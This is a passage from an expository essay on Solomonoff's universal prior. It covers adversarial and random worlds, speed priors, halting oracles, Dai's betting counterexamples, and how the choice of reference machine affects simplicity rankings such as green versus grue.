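and each of them prints at most one string. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so fewer than one in $2^c$ is compressible by more than $c$ bits. With $c=20$, that is fewer than one string in a million, whatever the value of $n$ and whatever the reference machine. A world drawn in this way is therefore almost certain to have no pattern worth finding.

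In such a world, the uniform prior is the right one, and it loses $n$ bits. A very short program computes it, so by dominance the universal prior loses at most $n$ bits plus a constant of perhaps 100 bits. Nobody who lacks the programmer's record of the flips can expect to lose less than $n$ bits.

People often cite these theorems to argue that a learning algorithm needs knowledge of its domain. Lattimore and Hutter object to the theorems' equal weighting, which amounts to the uniform prior over strings. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the assumption "seems absurd when applied to any real world situations", and that it would make general learning futile, which contradicts our experience. This is circular as an answer to a thoroughgoing sceptic, because past success in learning is evidence about the future only for someone whose prior already treats the past as informative about it. It also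 doesn't rule out the coin-flipping programmer, who could build a world that fits the uniform prior. A stronger reply is that an agent that starts from the universal prior loses about 100 bits if the world turns out to be patternless, while an agent that starts from the uniform prior keeps losing one bit for each bit it observes in every world that has a pattern.

Lattimore and Hutter show that when Solomonoff's prior replaces equal weights, some algorithm has an average loss below one half. They call this result extremely weak, since the gain may be tiny. They prove a stronger result for an algorithm that picks the simplest labelling consistent with what it has seen. Suppose the true rule for a million tiles takes 500 bits and the agent has heard a random tenth of them. If the constants in their bound add up to 1,000 bits, which fits their estimates, the algorithm mislabels at most about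 1.5 per cent of the rest.

The random choice of tiles matters. In one of their examples, sixteen four-digit binary strings are each labeled with their first digit. An algorithm that sees the first eight in numerical order sees only the label 0, concludes that every label is 0, and gets the other eight wrong. If coin flips determine which strings it sees, it will very likely find the rule. An agent watching a stream would recover soon after the ninth string because it gets corrected after each mistake, but an agent that must label everything at once can't recover this way, even if the world is simple.

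### A world that does the opposite

The fourth programmer has a copy of the agent's software and uses it to build the world. The construction comes from Putnam's argument, which showed earlier why no program computes the universal prior. Let $p$ be any predictor that a program can compute. At each tick, the world runs $p$ on the history so far and outputs the bit to which $p$ gave the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie, so $p$ never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half.

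The predictor incurs a loss of at least one bit per tick, or at least $n$ bits after $n$ ticks. But the world is just a program made of $p$ and a short loop, so another computable predictor that contains this program can predict every bit with zero loss. Thus $p$ fails to learn a sequence that a program can produce. Since $p$ could have been any computable predictor, no computable predictor learns all such sequences.

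(A computer can only approximate some probabilities, so it may be unable to recognise an exact tie. A comment on *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* gets round this by asking for a bit with probability below 0.6. The predictor then loses at least 0.74 bits per tick, which is still ruinous.)

Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, notes that people generally take Putnam's diagonal argument to prove that a universal method of prediction is impossible. He distinguishes two meanings of "universal". A method is universally reliable if it does nearly as well as someone who knows the true source, whatever that source is. It is universally optimal if, on any data, it does nearly as well as any other possible method. The contrary world shows that a computable $p$ is neither, even if we count only computable sources and methods.

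The world that defeats a predictor can be simple. Against the uniform prior, every tick is a tie, so the world prints zeros forever. Against Laplace's rule, it prints 0, then 1 (which now has probability 1/3), then 0 on a tie, then 1 at probability 2/5, and so on, producing the alternating string A. An agent that prefers short programs would learn either sequence immediately. The world that defeats a computable version of that agent is longer, but not by much more than the length of the agent's own code. So the argument applies equally to computable priors that favour simplicity, that favour complexity, or that an engineer has tuned to a source.

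No program can run the universal prior, so a programmed world cannot compute its predictions in order to contradict them. A programmer could instead let an idealised agent that uses the prior announce its predictions, and then contradict those. No program could compute the resulting world, but the universal prior would still dominate every computable predictor, so each of them would also lose nearly one bit per tick.

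An agent that people could build has no such escape. Suppose it approximates the universal prior by running all short programs for a billion steps before each prediction. This predictor is computable, so a world that runs the same computation and outputs the less probable bit will make its prediction wrong at every tick. With two billion steps the agent may learn that world, but another world built the same way will defeat it. Sterkenburg argues that approximating the universal prior does not give people a universal method, because someone must decide when to stop improving the estimate and issue a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the method is computable and therefore not universal, and if no program could make it, people cannot use the method. He concludes that any method people can use has restrictive assumptions built in, and that they do better to study those assumptions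 than to aim at a universal ideal.

This is a sound objection to the claim that an approximation inherits the universal prior's guarantee, but a weaker reason to expect failure in practice. Unless the agent announces its predictions, the contrary world must contain the agent's program, or one that gives the same predictions, and must do at least as much computing as the agent. A programmer who has the agent's code and wants it to fail can build such a world, but a world built without regard to the agent would have to contain such a program by accident.

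### A prior for worlds that someone had to compute

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber based a prior on the limits of the machines that run simulated worlds. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), he objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. In his earlier *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he considered what an observer inside a computed universe should believe about its "Great Programmer". The observer knows that the programmer had the resources to compute at least one copy of the observer, and can reasonably suppose that the programmer is less likely to run a computation the more resources it requires. *The New AI* turns this into a postulate that the total prior probability of all data that no method can compute within time $t$ is at most inversely proportional to $t$.

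The definition uses a procedure called FAST, which works in phases. In phase $i$ it runs every program $p$ of length $\ell(p)\le i$ for $2^{\,i-\ell(p)}$ steps. In phase 3, for example, one-bit programs get four steps, two-bit programs get two and three-bit programs get one. Each phase doubles the time that a program receives. Write $p\to_i x$ if $p$ prints $x$ within its allowance in phase $i$. The speed prior is

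$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\,\to_i\,x}2^{-\ell(p)} .$$

If $p$ takes $t$ steps to print $x$, it first succeeds in about phase $i = \ell(p)+\log_2 t$, where its weight is $2^{-i} \cdot 2^{-\ell(p)} \approx 2^{-2\ell(p)}/t$. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that summing these weights gives $S(x)$ up to a constant factor. They also propose a variant that counts length only once, with terms $2^{-\ell(p)}/t$. Under both priors, doubling a program's running time halves its weight.

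The table gives minus the base-2 logarithm of the weight that a single program contributes, leaving constants aside.

| Program | Universal prior | Schmidhuber's speed prior | Variant of Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits long, $2^{60}$ steps | 100 | 260 | 160 |
| 120 bits long, $2^{10}$ steps | 120 | 250 | 130 |
| 140 bits long, $2^{10}$ steps | 140 | 290 | 150 |

At a billion steps a second, the first program runs for 36 years and the others finish in about a microsecond. The universal prior ranks the slow program first, but both speed priors rank the 120-bit program above it. The speed priors differ on whether the 140-bit program also ranks above the slow one, because Schmidhuber's prior counts each of its extra bits twice.

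An agent gives up little by using a speed prior in a world that runs quickly. Suppose a 100-bit program takes $n^2$ steps to produce $n$ bits of history. After a million bits, the agent's total loss is at most about 100 bits with the universal prior, 140 with the variant and 240 with Schmidhuber's prior. More generally, Filan and colleagues show that in any deterministic world that takes polynomial time (at most some fixed power of $n$ steps for $n$ bits), the number of errors with either speed prior grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$. If a world's only short program needs $2^n$ steps, the agent's total loss with the universal prior is still at most the length of the program, but a speed prior's time penalty alone reaches $n$ bits, so an agent using one may learn nothing.

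The two kinds of prior also give different forecasts about our own universe, if we treat it as the output of a program. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber derives three predictions, the first being that the universe will not get many times older than it is now. If one program accounts for everything so far and its running time grows in proportion to the universe's age, its weight will have fallen to a tenth by the time the universe is ten times as old. The agent therefore gives the universe about one chance in ten of lasting that long. Under the universal prior, the weight would not fall.

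The second prediction is that large-scale quantum computing won't work well, since it would require too much computation from whatever runs the universe. The third is that apparent randomness, such as the timing of beta decay, comes from a fast pseudo-random generator that physicists have not found yet. The universal prior handles a fair coin well, needing about $n$ bits for $n$ flips. Schmidhuber's prior needs about $2n$, because a program for a patternless string is at least about as long as the string and its length counts double. Schmidhuber accepts this because he assumes that a deterministic program computes everything we observe, which he calls a more radical assumption than Solomonoff's. Filan and colleagues prove a good loss bound for their variant on random sources too, provided that a fast program can estimate the probabilities. They have not proved such a bound for Schmidhuber's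 prior and suspect that it does not hold there.

Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors are computable, but the methods in the paper take time exponential in the length of the history for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. Filan and colleagues use the contrary world to show that no polynomial-time method exists. If one did, the world that contradicts its predictions would also run in polynomial time. The prior would then have to make few errors there, but that world is built so that the prior errs at every tick. On histories that do come from a polynomial-time world, Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time to compute, but the estimated time contains a factor of about $2^{2\ell(p)}$, which is $2^{200}$ for a world with a 100-bit program.

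Someone who believes that a resource-limited programmer made the world has a good reason to prefer a speed prior, but would lose little by keeping the universal prior. FAST, the algorithm that defines Schmidhuber's speed prior, is a short program, so the universal prior dominates that speed prior, and its log loss on any data is at most a few hundred bits higher.

### A programmer who avoids simple rules

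The commenter's phrase about worlds where Occam's razor fails can also naturally be read as describing a world whose programmer dislikes simple rules and chooses only complicated ones. Suppose the programmer picks at random among all rules that take 1,000 bits to state and have no shorter statement. An agent that knows this policy, but not which rule was picked, has to spread its belief over nearly $2^{1000}$ rules and loses close to 1,000 bits while finding the right one. An agent using the universal prior loses about 1,020 bits plus a constant, where the extra 20 bits encode where the rule ends. Ignoring the constant, this loss is about 2 per cent more than the best the agent could have done, even though the world was designed to make Occam's razor fail.

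A comment on *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* makes a related point against the razor. If no program above some length can ever run in our universe, then there are finitely many possible programs, and an agent could weight them equally, or even favour the longest, and still learn. This is correct, so learning in the long run doesn't require a preference for simplicity. But favouring long rules can increase an agent's losses far more than it can reduce them. There are so many long rules that no agent can give each of them much weight, so favouring them saves a few bits per rule at best. There are few short rules, so a prior can give each of them much more weight, and an agent that favours long rules could lose 1,000 bits on a short rule that the universal prior learns with a loss of 100.

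A rule chosen for no reason causes no problem for a simplicity prior if the rule is short. If a rule is arbitrary because it contains many unexplained facts, the agent has to learn each fact as it encounters it, but so does any agent that wasn't given the facts in advance. All agents fail equally in a world without patterns. Only a world built to contradict the agent's predictions makes it fail where another agent could have learned from the same data. Such a world can be built against any agent whose predictions are computable, whether or not they favour simplicity.

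## Black boxes that are random or uncomputable

A world that contradicts an agent at every step has to contain the agent's program or match its computing power. Most sources have no such connection with the agent, but there may still be no short program that reproduces their output. For example, two sealed boxes might each emit one binary digit at a time, the first by flipping a fair coin and the second by giving answers that no program can compute.

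### A box that flips a coin

Suppose the first box has emitted a million digits with no visible pattern. The next thousand could all be 1s or form some particular irregular string. The fair-coin prior gives each of these a probability of $2^{-1000}$. The universal prior gives the irregular string about the same probability, but it gives the run of 1s far more, because a program can contain the first million digits and then print 1s forever. Compared with the fair-coin hypothesis, that program needs about 20 extra bits to specify when the copying stops (for a typical number near a million) and, say, 10 more to specify what to print afterwards. The agent therefore gives the run of 1s a probability of about $2^{-30}$, which is $2^{970}$ times the fair-coin probability.

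This enormous preference has almost no effect on the agent's predictions. A probability of $2^{-30}$ is about one in a billion, so the agent still expects an irregular continuation. Its total log loss exceeds the fair-coin prior's by at most about 100 bits, however many flips it sees, just as in the world that a programmer built from coin flips.

The LessWrong post *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* uses this to argue against the universal prior. It considers quantum coin flips, for which the Born rule (which gives the probabilities of quantum measurement results) makes every string equally probable. It argues that once an observer has seen a million flips, their complexity is already "sunk", so under the universal prior a simple continuation should look more probable than an irregular one. The post accepts that the universal prior stays within a constant factor of the uniform one,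 but claims that experiments should reveal this factor. According to the post, real quantum flips instead pass all known tests of randomness and show no bias towards simple strings.

But a constant factor in an agent's beliefs need not be detectable in the flips. If the coin is fair, the probability that the universal prior gives the actual string more than $2^k$ times its fair-coin probability is at most $2^{-k}$, since otherwise the prior's probabilities would add up to more than one. An agent with this prior should therefore expect the tests to come out as they have. The post also remarks that the universal prior gives the observed string a probability unimaginably close to zero, but so does the Born rule, which gives every string of a million flips a probability of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

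Commenters on a companion post, *Born rule or universal prior*, found the error in the idea of sunk complexity. The programs that contain the million digits and then switch to a pattern must specify when they switch, which the fair-coin hypothesis doesn't need to do. One commenter estimated that this takes about $\log_2 n$ extra bits after $n$ flips. Another pointed out that some huge values of $n$ have very short descriptions, so the number of extra bits is really $K(n)$, which can drop sharply at round numbers but still grows without limit. By Kraft's inequality, the values of $2^{-K(n)}$ sum to at most one across all $n$, so the total prior weight on switches at all future times is limited.

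If the agent's theories could use the word "now", they would not need to be longer to describe a later switch. The theory that the box switches to 1s now has the same length after ten flips as after ten million, so an agent that allowed it could keep expecting a switch at every flip. Programs in the universal prior can't refer to "now", because each one specifies an entire stream, regardless of what moment the agent has reached.

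Years later, the companion post's writer returned to the argument with a different test, which was to flip the coin, search for a short program that gives the same result, and count failure as evidence against the universal prior. The objection in reply was that the failure must also be evidence for something. If the agent shifts belief towards the uniform prior, it must have begun with a mixture of the two, and such a mixture is itself a universal prior. The writer agreed that "my argument doesn't work" and credited a comment by Wei Dai with showing why. The mistake was to picture the universal prior as a mixture of programs that each print one endless string. Random data get their probability from programs that print only as many digits as the programs themselves contain, like the copying programs on the toy machine.

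### A box that solves the halting problem

The second box outputs one digit for each program in a numbered list of all programs. The $n$-th digit is 1 if the $n$-th program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. No program can produce this sequence, because it could then be used to tell whether any given program stops. If a program $H$ could do that, someone could write another program that runs $H$ on its own code and then does the opposite of what $H$ predicts, so $H$ would be wrong about it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem in general, and computer scientists call an imaginary device that solves it a halting oracle.

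Dai (2007) objected in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* that computation is just a small subset of mathematics. A prior over programs gives no weight to the hypothesis that the box answers every halting question correctly, because no program does that. Bayes' rule can never raise a weight of zero. If the box answered a billion questions without a mistake, a human mathematician might become convinced that it was an oracle, but an agent with this prior never could. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, a discussion with the researchers Abram Demski and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Dai (2009) saw no reason to assume that our universe must be computable.

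Yudkowsky replied that the universal prior makes no such assumption and is meant to do as well as any computable probability distribution over the universe. A person who reasons about an oracle is presumably still carrying out a computation, so the prior already includes that person's predictions. The dominance bound supports him because it holds for every string, whatever its source. Even on the oracle's answers, a computable predictor $m$ can beat the universal prior by at most $K(m) + O(1)$ bits in total. Dai agreed that a human, if computable, could not win a prediction game against the universal prior.

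The universal prior predicts this box very well. Suppose that $h$ of the first million programs stop. A short routine containing $h$ can run all million programs in parallel, wait until $h$ of them have stopped, and print the complete list of answers. Specifying $h$ and the number one million takes about 40 bits, so if the rest of the routine takes 500, the agent's total log loss on a million answers is at most about 540 bits. This success depends on the prior being uncomputable, since any machine that could compute those predictions would need $h$ or equivalent information.

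Another box emits the binary digits of Chaitin's number $\Omega$, the probability that the reference machine halts on a program generated by coin flips. The digits are well defined, but no program can compress them by more than a constant, so the universal prior predicts them about as well as it predicts coin flips, losing about one bit on each. A commenter on *Does Solomonoff always win*, a post about betting against the universal prior, pointed out that a human with a private halting oracle could compute $\Omega$ and predict every digit.

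The commenter was less sure what would happen if the oracle were part of the agent's surroundings. In that case, the agent can learn to predict the digits of $\Omega$. Each new digit depends on one halting question, which is whether a search that adds up the weights of halting programs ever passes a certain value. If a box outputs the answer just before each digit, the agent at once learns the short program "copy the previous answer", and it can do so without believing that the answers come from an oracle.

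### From predictions to bets

Most agents have to act on their predictions, and a guarantee about log loss may not cover what they gain or lose by acting. *Does Solomonoff always win* compares three games between a computable human and a player that uses the universal prior.

In the first game, the players state probabilities and are scored by log loss, so the bound applies directly. In the second, they start with equal sums and bet part of their money on the next digit at even odds. A player who divides the whole sum between 0 and 1 in proportion to a prior $p$ has $2^n p(x)$ times the starting sum after $n$ rounds. By dominance, the universal player always has at least $2^{-k}$ times as much money as the human. With $k=100$, this bound would still let the human become about $10^{30}$ times as rich as the universal player.

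In the third game, which Dai had suggested, each player calls out 0 or 1 every round, winning a dollar if the call is correct and losing a dollar if it is wrong. If the sequence is always the opposite of the universal player's call, that player loses a dollar every round. The human can call 0 every time or 1 every time. The winnings of these two policies add up to zero, so at least one of them is level or ahead at any moment.

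Even here, the universal prior's total log loss is at most 100 bits more than the fair-coin prior's. It loses at least one bit per digit because it never gives the actual digit more than even odds, so the 100-bit limit means its probabilities must approach one half. If they favour the wrong digit by $\epsilon_t$ at round $t$, the $\epsilon_t$ sum to less than 35. A probability of 0.500001 gets almost the same log loss as 0.5, but in the third game the player has to turn it into a definite call, which loses a whole dollar.

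Yudkowsky accepted that such an environment is easy to construct, but called it "devilish" because it requires an adversary more powerful than the agent. A commenter on *Does Solomonoff always win* suggested letting the agent choose at random among computable strategies, giving more weight to those that have done well, so that the adversary can't know the agent's choice in advance. The usual guarantee for such methods is that, in games with bounded payoffs, the total shortfall grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

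Randomising doesn't help when one choice has permanent effects. In another commenter's example, the player chooses +1 or −1 in the first round, the universe then chooses +1 or −1 too, and every later round pays the product of the two numbers in dollars. Whatever the player's prior, and whatever odds it gives the two options, the universe can choose so that the player's expected payoff is zero or negative. Some computable player would have made the right choice and collected a dollar a round for ever.

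### The busy-beaver game

Yudkowsky asked for a more natural case, without a superior adversary. Dai answered with a sequence built from the busy beaver numbers BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, with the number of states doubling each time. It encodes each number as that many 1s followed by a 0. If BB counts steps, the sequence starts with one 1 and a 0, then six 1s and a 0, then 107 1s and a 0. The next 0 comes after BB(8) more 1s, which is far too many to write out.

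In every round, the player bets on 0 or on 1 for these payoffs:

| | The digit is 0 | The digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bet on 1 | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-100}$ |

A human who knows how the sequence works can't compute where the zeros will fall, but can still guess in the first few rounds, where that is practical, and bet on 1 every time after that. Between one 0 and the next, betting on 1 earns the length of the gap divided by $2^{100}$. From BB(8) onwards, this is vastly more than the single unit that a player who always bets on 0 would collect at the end of the gap.

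An agent that maximises its expected payoff bets on 0 whenever it gives a 0 a probability above $2^{-100}$. Under the universal prior, a 0 at a position that takes $b$ bits to describe, given the digits so far, has probability roughly $2^{-b}$. So the agent bets on 0 at every position with a description shorter than 100 bits. Dai's examples of such positions are twice the last busy beaver number, twice that number plus one, and three times its square plus four. All of these bets fail, because the next 0 comes at the next busy beaver number. For large machines, that number takes more than 100 bits to describe even given the earlier ones, so the agent bets on 1 when the 0 comes. It gives up $2^{-100}$ at each of the positions with short descriptions and gains nothing.

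Log loss gives the opposite ranking. A predictor that gives 0 a probability of $2^{-101}$ in every round would make exactly the human's bets, but it loses a tiny fraction of a bit on every 1, and over BB(8) rounds these losses add up to an astronomical total. Over the same stretch, the universal prior loses only about 83 bits for the table of an eight-state machine and perhaps a few hundred more for everything else. The guarantee compares the universal prior with computable probabilities, while the human's advantage comes from a policy that works without an accurate probability for any particular round.

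Dai describes this as reasoning about a probability function that one can define but not compute. The human knows that digit $i$ is certain to be the one given by the busy beaver sequence, and can prove that one policy earns more than another without computing either expected payoff. Similarly, someone who believes that a 0 has probability 1/BB(100) and pays BB(101) can tell that the bet is good without knowing either number.

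The human was told the rule and the agent wasn't, but the universal prior's guarantee is supposed to hold against any computable rival, however well informed.

Dai's claim that the agent does infinitely worse than the human faces a more serious difficulty, because it requires the wasted bets to continue gap after gap. Dai's argument treats the complexity of the earlier gaps as already accounted for. But as with the coin flips, a program that follows the true sequence for many gaps and then places a 0 at a simple position must also specify the gap in which it departs. If the rest of its instructions take 40 bits, 60 remain for the number of the gap, which is enough to guarantee wasted bets in trillions of gaps but not in all of them. The agent also gives up only $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$, of a unit on each wasted bet. The game shows that the log-loss guarantee doesn't extend to individual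 bets, but the argument doesn't establish an infinite shortfall.

Dai anticipated the complaint that busy beaver numbers grow so fast that the errors become extremely rare. In a slower version, each gap is the smallest number that takes more than 100 bits to describe, given the earlier gaps. Every smaller number can be described in 100 bits or fewer, so the agent bets on 0 in nearly every round of the gap and stops doing so just when the 0 comes. But this definition builds the agent's own threshold into the sequence, so the example looks much more like the contrary box that Yudkowsky had called devilish.

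By the end of the discussion, Dai accepted the log-loss bound, as long as players must state their probabilities as computable numbers, but denied that it settles how to make decisions. Yudkowsky did not respond to the busy-beaver game in that thread. In a later exchange, he granted that such symbolic reasoning might lead to better decisions in a universe with uncomputable physics, though not to better predictions of sensory experience.

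### A short description that is not a program

Calling adversarial environments rare requires a prior over all possible environments, including uncomputable ones. *Does Solomonoff always win* identifies no such prior and says that another of Dai's arguments makes the search for one look futile.

The argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twelve words". The phrase has eleven words, so it seems to define the number after all. Dai takes any probability distribution $P$ over whole numbers and lets $x$ be the smallest number to which $P$ gives a probability below $1/3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$. (The arrows stand for repeated powers, and $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ is a tower of 3s more than seven trillion levels high.) This description of $x$ is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give $x$ a reasonable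 probability, but by definition $P$ does not. Since $P$ could be any prior that we can define, no definable prior gives a reasonable probability to every object with a short description.

The usual reply, that this description of $x$ can't be used to compute $x$, is wrong when $P$ is computable. A program can then go through the numbers in order, calculate their probabilities and stop at the first one whose probability is small enough. If a short program computes $P$, a short program also computes $x$, so the universal prior gives $x$ a far higher probability than $P$ does. Dai's argument is therefore sound for computable priors, and like Putnam's it shows that none of them is universal.

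If $P$ is the universal prior, the search fails because a program can approximate the prior's values only from below, so it can never confirm that a number's probability will stay under the limit. No short program prints $x$, so $x$ is extremely complex by the universal prior's standard, and its low probability is appropriate. Dai replied that uncomputable physics might let somebody build a device that finds $x$ and shows it to us, and that we can't be certain no such physics exists.

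Demski asked whether the argument needs the assumption that only description length matters. Dai then restated the argument in terms of dominance. Let $x_n$ be the first object to which $P$ gives a probability below $1/3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow n$. Define a new prior $P'$ that gives $x_n$ the probability $1/3^n$ and rescales $P$ everywhere else. The ratio $P'(x_n)/P(x_n)$ grows without limit, so no constant multiple of $P$ dominates $P'$. Defining $P'$ may require a richer language than the one that defines $P$, but only one step up in Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages, where each language can define truth for the one below it.

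The halting box has the same structure. A prior over programs that can consult a halting oracle would include the box's true rule and would dominate the universal prior. But it would not include the rule of a box that answers halting questions about those more powerful programs, and so on up the hierarchy. Demski pointed out that uncomputable priors above Solomonoff's exist, including one of Schmidhuber's, but that an agent running on a computer could only approximate them, and the approximation, being computable, could not strictly dominate the Solomonoff prior. Demski still hoped for a prior with some further advantages, such as letting an agent explicitly recognise a halting oracle when it had enough evidence for one.

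## Two short theories compared in different programming languages

A prior that ranks hypotheses by program length depends on the programming language. In the earlier example of a million coin flips, the choice of language hardly mattered because it changed program lengths by only a constant of perhaps a few hundred bits. It matters much more when both hypotheses are shorter than that constant.

Theory A is that all emeralds are green, and theory B is that all emeralds are grue. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used "grue" in a 1955 puzzle to describe things that are green if examined before a certain day and blue otherwise. Miners examine one emerald a day and record its colour. A program for A prints "green" for every day, while a program for B prints "green" until that certain day and "blue" from then on.

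Suppose that in an ordinary language A's program takes 40 bits and B's takes 60. The extra 20 bits specify the day, and 20 bits are enough to pick out one day in about 2,870 years. A second language works the same way, except that its machine swaps "green" and "blue" in whatever it prints for that day and later. In this language, the 40-bit program for A prints B's record and the 60-bit program for B prints A's, so A now takes 60 bits and B takes 40. We can call the first language the green language and the second the grue language.

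Whether "green" or "grue" needs a date in its definition depends on the language you start with. An English speaker defines "grue" as green before a certain day and blue afterwards. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the day, green afterwards) would define "green" as grue before the day and bleen afterwards. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies Goodman's point to the universal prior. Which sequence counts as simple depends on which operations are primitive in the reference machine, so after a long run of zeros some universal priors predict another zero and others predict a one.

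### The invariance theorem

There is a limit to how far two languages can disagree. To imitate another machine $V$, a universal machine $U$ needs an interpreter, a string $q$ such that $U(qp)=V(p)$ for every program $p$. Write $c_U(V)$ for the length of the shortest such interpreter. The invariance theorem states that, for every string $x$,

$$K_U(x)\;\le\;K_V(x)+c_U(V).$$

To prove it, let $p$ be a shortest program that makes $V$ print $x$, which has $K_V(x)$ bits. Putting the interpreter $q$ in front of $p$ gives a program $qp$ that makes $U$ print $x$ and has $c_U(V)+K_V(x)$ bits, so the shortest program for $x$ on $U$ cannot be longer than that. The same argument with the machines exchanged bounds the difference in the other direction, so $K_U(x)$ and $K_V(x)$ never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter.

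The universal prior inherits the limit. Each program $p$ that adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to $M_V(x)$ has a counterpart $qp$ on $U$ with weight $2^{-c_U(V)}\,2^{-\ell(p)}$, and adding these up gives

$$M_U(x)\;\ge\;2^{-c_U(V)}\,M_V(x).$$

On any data at all, then, an agent that uses $U$ loses at most $c_U(V)$ bits more than one that uses $V$.

Suppose that the interpreters between the green and grue languages take 300 bits in each direction. The theorem then allows a theory's length to change by up to 300 bits, and a change of 20 is well within that. Given only the lengths in the green language, the theorem implies that A takes at most 340 bits in the grue language and B at most 360. Both lower limits are negative, so either theory could be over 300 bits shorter than the other. The theorem guarantees that both languages rank two theories in the same order only if their lengths differ by more than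 600 bits in one language, because one theory may grow by 300 bits while the other shrinks by 300.

The constant also has no upper limit that holds for every pair of languages. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a natural machine and a string of a million coin flips. The natural machine almost certainly gives this string a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He then builds a second machine that prints the million flips if its input is 0, and runs the rest of the input on the natural machine if the input begins with 1. This second machine is also universal, but it gives the same string a probability above one half. It needs one bit to imitate the natural machine, while the natural machine needs about a million bits to imitate the second machine.

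### Forty bits of evidence

The green language gives A a weight of $2^{-40}$ and B a weight of $2^{-60}$, so an agent using it starts with odds of $2^{20}$, or about a million to one, for A. An agent using the grue language starts with the same odds for B. The second agent needs 40 bits of evidence to reach the first agent's starting odds, which means evidence that is $2^{40}$ times as probable under A as under B.

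Suppose the mine's instrument misreports the colour once in 1,025 readings on average. A reading of "green" after the chosen day is then 1,024 times as probable under A as under B, so it provides 10 bits of evidence for A.

| Green readings after the day | Evidence for A in bits | Odds in the green language | Odds in the grue language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a million to one for A | a million to one for B |
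| 1 | 10 | a billion to one for A | a thousand to one for B |
| 2 | 20 | a trillion to one for A | even |
| 3 | 30 | $10^{15}$ to one for A | a thousand to one for A |
| 4 | 40 | $10^{18}$ to one for A | a million to one for A |

The ratio between the two agents' odds never changes. They come to agree because a million to one and $10^{18}$ to one both amount to near certainty.

Defenders of the universal prior consider this a small problem. Simple machines can usually simulate one another with a few hundred bits of input, they say, so changing the machine delays learning by only a few hundred bits. This matters to somebody with only a few bytes of data, but with so little data the prior strongly affects the result of any Bayesian method. Somebody with several kilobytes of stock prices, particle collisions or English sentences will barely notice the delay. The delay would also be small for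 the barcodes, where an extra 300 bits would postpone learning the check rule by about 90 codes.

In *The One True Razor*, Tyler accepts the argument from short interpreters when the things compared are much larger than the interpreter. But he objects that people use Occam's razor to choose between scientific theories and between arguments, which are often small. Andrei Soklakov goes further, arguing that an unknown constant, even a modest one, makes it impossible to use the razor to choose between simple hypotheses.

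The emeralds add a further difficulty because A and B make the same predictions until the chosen day. Miners could examine emeralds for a century before then and record several kilobytes of data without finding any evidence for one theory over the other. All that time, the agent with the grue language would favour B by a million to one. After the chosen day, it would lose about 20 bits over a few readings and then switch to A. The invariance theorem limits how often this can happen. If the agent can lose at most 300 bits more than its rival, it can make at most 15 such mistakes at 20 bits each, however long the record gets. The theorem bounds the total excess loss over the whole record, but it is little help to a jeweller who must decide the week before the chosen day whether to promise a customer green emeralds.

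### Looking for a natural language

Because data can't always settle the matter in time, another option is to agree on a language beforehand. Tyler reviews several proposals, including FORTRAN 77, an old programming language that is small, completely specified and familiar to many people. Its supporters point out that it can express interpreters for other languages concisely, but this repeats the earlier argument, and both emerald theories are far shorter than such an interpreter. FORTRAN also has built-in words for the sine and the logarithm because engineers needed them, so theories that use these functions are shorter for a reason unrelated to their truth.

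A very small Turing machine has less room for this kind of bias. One known universal machine has four states and six symbols. Its rule table has 24 entries, each giving a new state, a symbol to write and a direction to move, so the whole table takes about 134 bits. That is too small to hold a million coin flips, but A and B differ by only 20 bits, and the table has plenty of room for a bias of that size, even if nobody intended it. It is also unclear which machine is smallest. Others have more states and fewer symbols, and ranking them requires deciding how to weigh states against symbols. Measuring size in another model of computation might lead to yet another choice.

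Tyler then considers measuring complexity with physical machines, since real devices run on the actual laws of nature. But we don't fully know those laws, and we can't build extremely small machines. What devices can do also changes as they shrink, as quantum computers show, so the measure would change with technology. Another problem is that the shortest physical "program" for the mine's record might be a device that digs up an emerald every day and displays it. That device would produce A's record if emeralds are green and B's record if they are grue, so we would have to know which theory was true before we could say which was simpler.

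An abstract version of physics avoids this. Tyler's example is a three-dimensional reversible cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule that can also run backwards. But the automaton must be given information that a physical machine can get by experiment. To describe a gold atom hitting a lead crystal, a physical machine can stage the collision, while the automaton needs the relevant physical constants, many of which appear to have no short description. There are also many automata to choose from. Some allow a machine to build itself more memory as it runs, while others require all the memory to be present in the starting configuration, which makes that configuration larger. Tyler finds it unclear which kind is closer to real physics, and concludes that different versions of the razor suit different circumstances.

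### Müller's random walk among computers

Müller tried to derive the choice from mathematics alone. His starting point is the lopsided relation between the natural machine and the one that hides a million coin flips: the second imitates the first easily, but not the other way round. Perhaps unnatural computers are in general hard to imitate. If so, one could give each universal computer $U$ a weight $\mu(U)$ that reflects how readily other computers imitate it, and define the probability of a string $s$ as an average over all of them:

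$$P(s)=\sum_{U}\mu(U)\,P_U(s).$$

Here $P_U(s)$ is the chance that $U$ prints $s$ on random input.

Müller uses a random walk to find the weights. After a computer has read one bit, it treats the rest of its input as a possibly different computer would. The walk starts at any universal computer, feeds it random bits one at a time, and moves after each bit to the computer it has become. If one of the two possible bits would lead to a computer that is no longer universal, the walk takes the other. The walk goes straight from the machine with the hidden string to the natural machine, but the way back requires about a million particular bits. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each computer, those shares would serve as the weights, and machines with large hidden strings would get tiny weights.

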